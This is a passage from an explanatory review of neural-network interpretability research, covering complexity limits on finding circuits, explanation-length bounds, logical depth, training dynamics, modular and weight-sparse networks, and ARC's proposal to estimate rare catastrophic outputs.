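In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) argue that being able to see and change everything inside a trained network doesn't make the search for circuits efficient. They also argue that theories could be just as hard to find inside networks as outside them, though many scientists hope this access will make theories of language or vision easier to extract from a network than to discover by studying people.

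The proofs support the point about access, since every method they cover can read all the weights. The comparison with studying people is more speculative, because it depends on the worst case being typical and on finding a small circuit being a necessary step. But Nanda and colleagues explained most of what their adding network does without looking for the smallest set of neurons that could do it.

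### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably match a network on a continuous range of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. In exchange for this guarantee, they accept a weaker form of minimality.

Researchers place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and give both the same input. A verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount for any input in a given range. A similar set-up tests the circuit when researchers replace the values of the neurons outside it. The verifier covers every value those neurons could take for inputs in the range, rather than just zero or an average.

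The researchers distinguish four degrees of minimality, using a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, "x₁ XOR x₂", "x₁ XOR x₂" and 0. The network combines these results with XOR, and everything cancels except x₂.

| Circuit | What it computes | Degree of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| Parts 1 to 5 | x₂ | Removing at least one of the parts breaks it |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | x₂ | Removing any single part breaks it |
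| Parts 2 and 4 | x₂ | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| Part 1 | x₂ | No smaller circuit works |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing either one alone breaks the three-part circuit, but removing both leaves it working. This can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. It plays the same role here as the rule that extra facts never hurt in the averaged loan decisions. When monotonicity holds and no single part can be removed without breaking the circuit, no group of parts can be either.

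For a network divided into 1,000 parts, the halving method needs about 10 checks and gives the weakest degree of minimality. Repeatedly trying to remove each part until none can be removed takes up to about 500,000 checks and gives the next degree. The strongest degree can require a search that grows exponentially with the number of parts. The researchers reduce this work by looking for small groups of parts whose removal breaks the behaviour, since every working circuit must include at least one part from each group.

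Each check takes far more computation than running the circuit on one input, because it covers infinitely many inputs. Exact verification is possible for networks made of simple on-or-off neurons like ARC's, but verifiers usually save time by calculating bounds on the outputs. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can't certify the circuit even if it is faithful, and the search has to keep parts it could have dropped.

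Hadad and colleagues tested the method with a leading verifier on image-recognition networks that are standard in verification research, and obtained circuits with proven guarantees. Circuits they found by sampling could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input. The experiments didn't include language models. To apply the method to larger networks, researchers can reduce the number of checks by treating each filter or attention head as a single part, but the resulting circuit doesn't show how those parts work.

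## How short can a complete explanation be?

A complete explanation is a shortcut in description only if it is shorter than the system it describes. Hardness proofs limit how quickly anyone can find an explanation but don't limit its length. Someone with unlimited time to search might still end up with one that is too long to read.

### Structure and noise

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. The programming language matters little, because a program written in one language can run in another through an interpreter, which adds the same number of bits however long the string is.

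One line of code can print a million zeros. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results. Only about one string in a thousand has a program that is even ten bits shorter than the string itself. If every second bit in a million-bit string copies the bit before it, and the rest are random, the shortest program has about half a million bits.

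By this measure, the coin flips are the most complex of the three, although they have no structure to understand. *Sophistication* is meant to measure only the structure. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set of strings in which the given string is a typical member. The coin flips are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which takes one line to describe, so their sophistication is low.

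| A million bits of | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | About a hundred bits | About a hundred bits |
| Coin flips | About a million bits | About a hundred bits |
| Coin flips, each written twice | About half a million bits | A few hundred bits |
| English text | Unknown, but well under a million bits | Unknown, but probably much larger than the others |

A trained network's weights contain both structure and noise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that any strange property of a network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. ARC's 10-weight network, for example, takes 320 bits to store at 32 bits per weight. Suppose that one in 2⁴⁰ settings of those weights does the task as well as the trained network, in line with ARC's estimate of how much optimization training applied. A program could list all of these settings and identify the network by its position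 in the list, which takes about 280 bits plus a short description of the task. Most of those 280 bits could easily have been different. An exact description of the weights has to include them, but someone trying to understand the network can ignore most of them.

No procedure can calculate either quantity for every string. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that any given system of mathematical proof has a limit, and that the system can't be used to prove that a particular string's complexity is above it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) says this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So someone might find a description of, say, 100,000 bits for a particular network of several gigabytes, but nobody can prove that there isn't one.

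### Explanations that never disagree with the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. If an explanation gives the same output as the model on every input, any program that computes the explanation also computes the model, so that program can't be shorter than the shortest program for the model. A shorter explanation must differ from the model on at least one input.

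The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't show that any particular model is complex. If the 227,000-weight network that adds numbers gets every answer right, "add and take the remainder after division by 113" is a complete description of its outputs. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a shorter explanation will be wrong, which might be once in a trillion inputs.

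Rao also gives bounds for functions whose output can't change faster than a set rate. The length of an explanation for these functions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a table with ten values for each input needs 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. This growth applies to the hardest functions in the class, since the class also includes the function that always outputs zero. Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for part of the input space.

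### A bound that depends on performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality that links the length of a complete explanation to how well the system performs. With lengths in bits, it is:

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[L·|e_X|] + small terms ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

X is a prompt, Y is a correct output for it, and E means the average over the prompts and outputs that occur in use.

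Q(Y|X) is the probability the system assigns to the correct output. Its negative logarithm, the log perplexity, measures how badly the system did. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives three, so a better system has a lower average log perplexity.

The explanation e_X for prompt X has |e_X| characters, each of which takes up to L bits, or 7 for plain English text. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the prompt. The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

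To prove the inequality, we turn any complete explanation into a program for the correct output. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each possible output, with each section as wide as its output's probability. A binary fraction inside a section identifies that section's output. For a section of width 1/8, the fraction needs about three digits, plus up to four more to make sure it is safely inside.

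Anyone with the prompt, the explanation and this fraction can recover the output by using the explanation to calculate the probabilities, drawing the sections, and finding the one that contains the fraction. The explanation and the fraction, together with fixed decoding instructions, are therefore a program that produces the output from the prompt, and it can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If the system performs well, the fraction is short, so the explanation must make up most of the program's length.

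In an extreme case, there is only one question, and its only correct answer is a particular string of a million random bits. A system that always gives this answer has a log perplexity of zero, but a complete explanation of the system needs about a million bits because it has to contain the answer.

### How much length the bound requires

Complex outputs make explanations long only when the system can predict them. If the correct output is instead a fresh string of a million random bits each time, it is just as complex as before, but even the best possible system can give it a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000. The log perplexity is then a million bits, which satisfies the inequality even if the explanation is very short. "Every string is equally likely" is a complete explanation of this system.

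The bound is also weak for any single reply. A program can always contain the output word for word, so C(Y|X) can't be much larger than the output. A reply of 3,000 characters has at most 21,000 bits, so the inequality can't require an explanation of the system's behaviour on that prompt to be much longer than 3,000 characters, which people can read in three minutes.

A bound for the whole system can be much stronger. We can treat a million questions as one long prompt and their answers as one long output. Suppose each answer is an arbitrary fact worth 10 bits, such as which of 1,024 codes belongs to a certain product, and the system gives each correct answer a probability of 90%. The answers contain 10 million bits, and the log perplexity accounts for only about 150,000. A complete explanation therefore needs about 9.85 million bits, or 1.4 million characters.

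Suzuki and Wang use a reading speed of 238 words per minute, or about 4 billion bits per year without breaks. At that speed, the million facts would take about 21 hours to read, and a billion facts would take nearly two and a half years. Reading the weights of a model with 1 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take four years.

Most of this length comes from the facts rather than from how the system uses them. "It looks up the product in a table" might explain the mechanism well, but it isn't a complete explanation under Suzuki and Wang's definition because it doesn't determine the answers. They accept this and recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for an application. Where lower performance is acceptable, people could also use a simpler system they can explain completely.

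Nobody can calculate the complexity of correct outputs for a task like conversation. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is high, because text generation performed poorly until people built very large models. They leave open how short an explanation could be if it were allowed to be slightly wrong, as most of the explanations researchers want are.

### The complete description of AlphaZero

The inequality limits the length of an explanation but not the time it takes to use. AlphaZero shows how much this matters. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so the rules of chess, the training program and a random seed determine every one of its weights. This description is complete and very short compared with the network. (It also has to specify the exact arithmetic, since differences in rounding could change the result.)

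But we can learn almost nothing from the training program about how AlphaZero plays. Someone who had only this description would have to repeat the training to find out how the network evaluates a position. Finzi and colleagues put that training at thousands of hours on Google's specialized chips, whereas running the finished network takes a fraction of a second. So although the training program is a very short description of the network, it is far worse than the weights for predicting a move.

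Language models don't have such a short description, unless we treat the training data as already available. The 1-billion-weight model from the first section has about 16 billion bits of weights, while its 20 billion training tokens take up roughly 320 billion bits before compression, with a vocabulary of 50,000.

The researcher at ARC suggests that a useful account of AlphaZero might consist of a series of programs. The shortest would be the training program, the next would be longer but run faster, and so on. This series is based on *time-bounded* Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a set number of steps. As the time limit falls, the shortest program stays the same length or gets longer.

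Finzi and colleagues observed a trade-off of this kind in networks trained to predict the cellular automaton rule 54, which produces small patterns that travel across the row and collide. Some networks had to predict a much later row directly, while others could work through the rows in between. With a small computing budget, the networks that predicted directly did better, and the estimated length of their description grew with the budget, probably because they were learning more about the travelling patterns and their collisions. Above a certain budget, the networks that worked step by step suddenly did better, and the best description became much shorter. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

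A longer explanation can be worth having because it saves time. An account of AlphaZero's knowledge of openings and tactics would be longer than its training program, but someone could use it to predict a move without training the network again.

### Logical depth

In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this hidden computation called *logical depth*, which is the time it takes to produce an object using a program that is nearly as short as possible. A million zeros are shallow because a very short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow because their shortest program just prints a stored copy of them. An object is deep if it has a short program but every program of nearly that length takes a long time to produce it.

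AlphaZero's weights may be deep, but nobody has proved it. There could be an equally short program that produces the same weights much faster.

Bennett's *slow growth law* states that a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with a tiny probability if the process is random. A shallow object has a short program that runs quickly. Adding a short, fast process to the end of that program gives a short, fast program for the new object, so the new object is normally shallow too. It could be deep if its shortest program is much shorter than the combined one, but Bennett's proof shows that a random process is very unlikely to produce such an object.

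The law limits how fast someone can make a deep network from a simple start. If AlphaZero's weights are deep, no short and fast program can produce them from the rules of chess. Any explanation detailed enough to rebuild the weights quickly must also be deep, so nobody could write it quickly from the rules alone.

None of this shows that analysing the finished network is slow. The slow computation has already happened, so someone who has the weights is no longer starting from a shallow object and may be able to extract even a deep explanation quickly. For example, computers took months to calculate tables that give the correct result for every chess position with up to seven pieces, but looking up a position takes a moment.

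A shallow object can still be hard to analyse. Scrambling a random password takes a microsecond, so the result is shallow, but recovering the password from it may be practically impossible. Depth measures the work needed to produce an object, while the difficulty of analysing it depends on what someone wants to know and how the object stores that information.

### Measuring how far a network compresses

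Nobody can calculate the shortest description of a network, but researchers can look for short ones by encoding how it was trained. Finzi and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

In *prequential coding*, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network's current predictions to compress each piece of training data, and both sides then train on it. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. To estimate the network's share of the message, we subtract the bits needed to encode the same data with the trained network from the message's length. The difference is the total amount by which the loss during training exceeded the final loss.

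Suppose the loss of the model with 1 billion weights averages 0.2 bits per token above its final value over 20 billion training tokens. The estimate is then 4 billion bits, a quarter of the 16 billion that the weights take up. This subtraction is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee that a description of that length exists.

*Requential coding* does produce an actual description of a second network, called the student. A teacher network learns from real data, and the student learns from text that the teacher generates. Since the receiver has an identical copy of the student, the number of bits the sender needs depends only on how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. If the two agree closely, each piece of text takes very few bits to send, even when the text itself is unpredictable. The description reproduces the student exactly, though the student is not an exact copy of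 the teacher.

Requential coding typically gives estimates several times smaller than prequential coding does. Finzi and colleagues used it on networks of up to 160 million weights, trained on web text, chess games or small images. In each case, the description of the network was a tiny fraction of the total information, and the rest was details of the data that the network couldn't predict. For the images, those details made up over 99% of the total. Web text produced the longest network descriptions and images the shortest.

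These figures separate structure from noise in the data, much as sophistication does, but for a learner with limited computing power. Rule 30, for example, has a very short complete description, but networks trained to predict it many steps ahead learned almost nothing, so nearly all of its output counted as noise.

According to *Requential Coding* (2026), measuring a description's length in this way takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. Each step uses a full training update for the teacher, another for the student, and a forward pass to generate the text, which takes a third as much computation as an update. Someone who receives the description also has to repeat the student's training to recover its weights. So a compressed network of this kind has the same drawback as AlphaZero's training program, and its length is a poor indication of how easily a person could understand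 it.

### Scoring explanations by their length

Description length could still help researchers choose between explanations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a score made up of the explanation's length and the number of extra bits needed to make it match the model.

For example, a table of the adding network's answers to all 12,769 pairs takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule "add and take the remainder" takes perhaps a few hundred. If the network got ten pairs wrong, we could correct the rule by listing those pairs and the network's answers to them, at about 20 bits each. The rule and its corrections would still be far shorter than the table.

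However, the rule doesn't explain how the network adds. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require an explanation to describe each part of the model well enough that someone could approximately reconstruct what that part does. "This part computes a mathematical function" is true of every part but doesn't meet this requirement. They prefer the shortest explanation that is accurate enough. The person using the explanation decides how accurate it must be and on which inputs.

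An explanation's length is harder to define than its accuracy because it depends on what the reader already knows. The words "Fourier transform" may be enough for a mathematician, while someone else might need a chapter. Instead of asking people, Gauderis and colleagues use a measurable upper limit on length, based on the model's own structure. They then look for ways to rearrange the model into simpler parts without changing what it computes. Like ARC's surprise accounting, this gives researchers a number to improve.

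If explanations were scored on length alone, AlphaZero's training program would count as an almost perfect one, because it is short and reproduces every weight. Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how long a description may take to run, and Gauderis and colleagues avoid it by requiring explanations in terms that people can interpret.

### Explanations that nobody reads

The argument against complete explanations depends on the reader being human. Suzuki and Wang prove that some explanations must be long, then point out that people can't read or remember that much. A computer can read 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) in seconds.

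This is why ARC can accept explanations as long as the network. The researcher at ARC describes them as advice for an algorithm that estimates something about the network's behaviour. People would see only the estimate, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure, and would need good reasons to trust the algorithm.

A description that people don't need to read can be any length, but not every long description is useful. The weights are already a complete description that a computer can read, and the usual way to learn something from them is to run the network. Another description of the same length is an improvement only if it arranges the information so that an algorithm can answer some question with less computation.

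## Does watching or shaping training make the result easier to explain?

The code that trains a network is much easier to understand than the network it produces. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) conclude that researchers should aim to understand the training. Their main advice is that neuroscientists should study how brains develop and learn before trying to explain what the resulting connections do.

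Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. The architecture (the network's layout), the objective and the learning rule are short enough to teach in a course, and people who know them can build new variants and predict roughly how those will behave. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it recognises a cat except by pointing to them.

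Lillicrap and Kording expect the weights to be hard to summarise this way, because most of what the weights contain comes from a complicated world. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to avoid losing. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, and any short list would leave out rules that matter a great deal. Recognising objects also depends on many arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and often belong to children or clowns. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 weights, and the shrunken networks were no easier to understand.

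Someone can understand a training method perfectly and still not understand the network it produces. The description of the method is short only because it leaves out the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording agree can't be communicated compactly. It also doesn't answer most questions about a particular network. Nanda and colleagues' adding networks were all trained the same way but used different frequencies. To find out which frequencies a given network uses, or what its error rate is, someone has to examine its weights or repeat its training.

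Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day find an intermediate language for trained networks. They doubt it will resemble the physics of gases, where temperature and pressure summarise the behaviour of many atoms, because brain cells, unlike atoms in a gas, are not interchangeable. Some networks do have compact summaries, though. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring confines its activity to six dimensions. So the argument against compact summaries is strongest for networks whose tasks are as complicated as recognising photographs.

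### Watching a circuit form

Researchers can also follow one network through training by studying saved copies of its weights, called checkpoints. The best-known discovery made this way concerns *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mr Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr".

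*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form abruptly, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text. This shift didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it happened the same way when the researchers trained some small models on different data. The models also got worse at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern, as we would expect if they had started to rely on induction heads.

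*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined the process in a smaller setting, using a transformer whose loss suddenly dropped almost to zero when its induction circuit formed. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had helped directly through their connection to the output. After the drop, cutting that connection lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A checkpoint can therefore reveal a mechanism that the finished network no longer needs.

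Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, went further and simplified both the task and the transformer to make the mathematics possible. They proved that training could move the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for the induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the input's length. This is a shortcut for predicting one event in training, in that simplified setting.

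Checkpoints can also show that a sudden change has a gradual cause. Small networks trained on arithmetic often *grok*, meaning they start to answer new problems correctly long after they have mastered their training examples. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learning division modulo 97 got at least 99% of the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It got almost no new ones right for tens of thousands of steps, and reached 99% on those after about 79,000. Nanda and colleagues had found that the trigonometric structure in their adding network grew gradually during the apparent delay. They knew what to look for in the checkpoints because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network, so in this case the checkpoints did not lead them to the explanation.

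### Tracking features and geometry

Researchers can use a *crosscoder* to compare checkpoints of a language model. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints to find features that appeared, persisted or disappeared. It also measured when each feature began to affect the model's performance on tasks such as handling irregular plural nouns.

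Such a history can depend heavily on which checkpoints go into it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the weights that turn a model's final activity into a score for each token, in models with 160 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In the 1-billion-weight model, 24.1% of features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted a new dictionary for the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Ignoring those early steps in the original dictionary still gave 25.4%, so the difference came from which checkpoints they had used to fit the dictionary. A crosscoder is also larger than a dictionary for the finished model alone, because it needs separate output weights for every checkpoint, and the second dictionary used 32 checkpoints.

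Another approach is to study how the loss changes with the weights. In *singular learning theory*, a solution is simpler if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. For small ε, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², halving ε halves the area of these settings, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁² and the second weight makes no difference, λ is 1/2.

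*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes learning as a competition between fitting the data and keeping λ low. In the theory's usual approximation, an ideal learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while B has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 20. With 5,000 examples, B's better fit is worth 50 and its extra complexity costs 85, so the learner prefers A. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 92, and it switches to B. This would explain why networks develop in stages. Gradient descent isn't an ideal learner of this kind, however, so researchers have to check whether real networks behave in the same way.

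To connect the geometry with particular parts of a network, *Structural Inference* (2025) measures how each part responds to slight changes in the mix of data. The responses picked out the induction circuit in a small language model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that they did so in four training runs of a model with 3 million weights, and maps how this structure develops during training. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to a model with 14 million weights and finds responses to hundreds of patterns, from sentence endings to mathematics and code.

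Researchers already knew about the induction circuit, which made it a good test but meant that finding it saved no work. It is also unclear exactly what researchers' estimates of λ measure. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) argues that in practice they reflect a simplified version of the data. Findings conflict even on the general course of training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that models with 170 million weights first moved from sharper regions of the loss to flatter ones, the opposite of what earlier work had reported.

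Checkpoints have therefore taught researchers a lot about when structure forms, but there is little evidence that they reduce the work of explaining the final network. The clearest savings still come from evolved systems, such as Thompson's circuit and the Avida programs, where someone could trace a new ability to a particular mutation. A step of gradient descent adjusts nearly all the weights slightly, so there is usually no single step to blame. (Researchers could instead update an explanation alongside the network at every step of training.)

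### Rewarding separate parts

If the record of training doesn't help much, researchers can try to change what training produces. A *modular* network has groups of parts with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Such a network can be far easier to dissect. Testing every combination of 20 parts takes about a million tests, but only 2,048 if the parts form two groups of ten that don't affect each other.

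Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed in 2005 that changing the goal during evolution can produce modular circuits. In one task, a circuit had to check whether exactly one of x and y was 1 and exactly one of z and w was 1. Another task replaced the middle "and" with "or". A circuit with a separate part for each pair could switch tasks by changing only the part that combined the two results. Circuits evolved under alternating goals became modular, while those evolved for one fixed goal generally did not. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) add that varying the goal this way can make evolution much faster, and they analyse the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

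Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks to report whether eight pixels showed an object on both the left and the right, a task described in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. Selection for performance alone produced networks that weren't modular and were slow to adapt to new environments. Adding a penalty for connections made them modular. In later simulations from *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), a penalty for connections also produced networks whose modules were arranged in a hierarchy, and these networks performed better than those evolved without the penalty.

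Neither method is a general way to produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* found that alternating the target did not increase modularity in its model of interacting genes under any combination of settings. In another gene model, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that having few connections strengthened the trend towards modularity, but so did randomly disturbing the network's starting state. The main experiments examined why modularity evolves and how it affects adaptation, so they don't show how much work modularity would save someone trying to explain the result.

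### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections in small language models. After every training update, their program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share it kept started at 100% and fell steadily over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program also set about three quarters of the activity at each point in the network to zero.

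The researchers trained the models to predict Python code, then gave them 20 simple tasks. Each task was a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The program froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

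The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the network predicts. The circuit's four main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to trace the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

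A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, which the network correctly treats as a list inside a list, but two among twenty give 0.1, which it treats as a single list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The explanation was useful for coarse-grained prediction, because it let them identify a kind of input that would cause errors before they tested any.

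These were favourable cases, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day interpreting each one by hand. The components in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, not counting some that the simplified account leaves out, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. The automatic search also took 256 runs for each combination of model and task.

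Weight-sparse training makes circuits much easier to find. Its largest drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. If the same ratio held for the 1-billion-weight model in the first section, training a sparse equivalent would take between 10²² and 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁰.

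For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still list as a problem in 2026. Gao and colleagues also say the method can't produce an interpretable model as capable as the most advanced ones.

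An explanation of a sparse model also doesn't necessarily explain the dense model that people use. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate each layer's activity from one to the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect. This suggests that the two models share some structure, at least for simple tasks. Training a sparse model on one narrow but important behaviour might keep the amount of computation manageable.

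A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time in sparse models, but not in dense models. It compares OpenAI's sparse model with Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million weights. The first was trained only on code and the second on general text, so sparsity may not account for the whole difference between them. The paper also makes a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model that were both trained on simple stories.

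### Pictures that people bred

How orderly a network is inside can also depend on how the search reached it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks that produce the same picture but were developed in different ways. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures, chose the ones they liked and bred new ones from them. Each picture came from its own small network, which took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Evolution started with very small networks and occasionally added neurons and connections.

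The researchers took a bred network that draws a skull, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two outputs looked identical. The networks' only inputs are positions, so each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which let the researchers compare the networks neuron by neuron. In the bred network, the left and right sides matched from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons dealt with features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures were irregular patches, and the symmetry appeared only at the output.

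Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation *unified* and *factored* because the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. In a *fractured* and *entangled* network, separate pieces do the same job, and features that should be independent interfere with one another. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture.

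Lehman and Stanley (2026) give a simpler example in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. A unified network can compute the absolute value of x as k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k equal to 1. Changing k changes the slope on both sides of zero. A network with unrelated weights for each side could fit the same examples, but someone who knew what a weight did on one side would learn nothing about the other. How a network is organised also affects later learning. When Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on positive numbers only, the unified ones stayed more accurate on negative numbers.

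The skull comparison supports the conclusion that two networks can behave identically and differ greatly in how easily people can follow them. It can't establish how often gradient descent produces a fractured network. The paper covers three pictures (the skull, a butterfly and an apple), chosen from thousands that people had already selected for their appeal. The trained networks also used an expanded version of the layout that had evolved for each picture, because gradient descent failed in all three attempts on the skull's original layout. Gradient descent can find a unified solution, as it did in the adding network, which uses the same trigonometry for every pair of numbers.

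The comparison also doesn't isolate the cause. The bred skull had no fixed target, grew from a smaller network and depended on human taste. Its ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later changes could build on that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of evolution, aimed at existing Picbreeder images, produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests having a fixed target matters more than whether the search uses evolution or gradient descent.

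Their evidence about large language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese each time. It may have used different mechanisms for the two sums, but nobody examined its internals to check. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean that it had a unified method for addition or only that it had covered more cases.

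Several 2026 papers describe attempts to get the same order without human breeders. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions by itself, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats the Picbreeder experiment with AI models choosing the pictures. It examines the network behind one skull picture, which is less fractured than the trained one but lacks separate controls for features like the mouth and eyes.

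Sheppard and colleagues train a network alongside an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the first one's activity. The first network gets a better score when its activity is easy to rebuild, which favours regular patterns because they are easier to compress. The internal pictures of a butterfly network became visibly more orderly. On division modulo 97, the typical transformer trained this way grokked in about a twelfth as many steps as one trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. That figure leaves out the computation the autoencoder takes. If the gain remains once that is counted, encouraging regularity could reduce the computation needed to train some networks, whereas weight-sparse training increases it at least a hundredfold.

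## Can explaining a network cost no more than training it?

Researchers who take apart a trained network can't say in advance how much work it will involve. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a general answer, but it is still a conjecture. ARC thinks every network has an explanation that lets a program estimate the network's average behaviour at least as efficiently as sampling does. It also thinks a computer can find this explanation during training, with about as much computation as training takes.

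ARC wants such estimates to make AI systems safer. In a plan it describes, a second AI system, the catastrophe detector, classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers then look for the kinds of input most likely to lead to a catastrophe and train the model to reduce that risk. For this they need to know how often the detector would raise an alarm, which they can't measure by sampling if alarms are very rare. In the example from the first section, a catastrophe required three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Knowing this made sampling feasible, because people could count how often each condition occurred instead of waiting for all three to occur together. Understanding what produces each condition might reduce the number of runs needed even further.

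### The matching sampling principle

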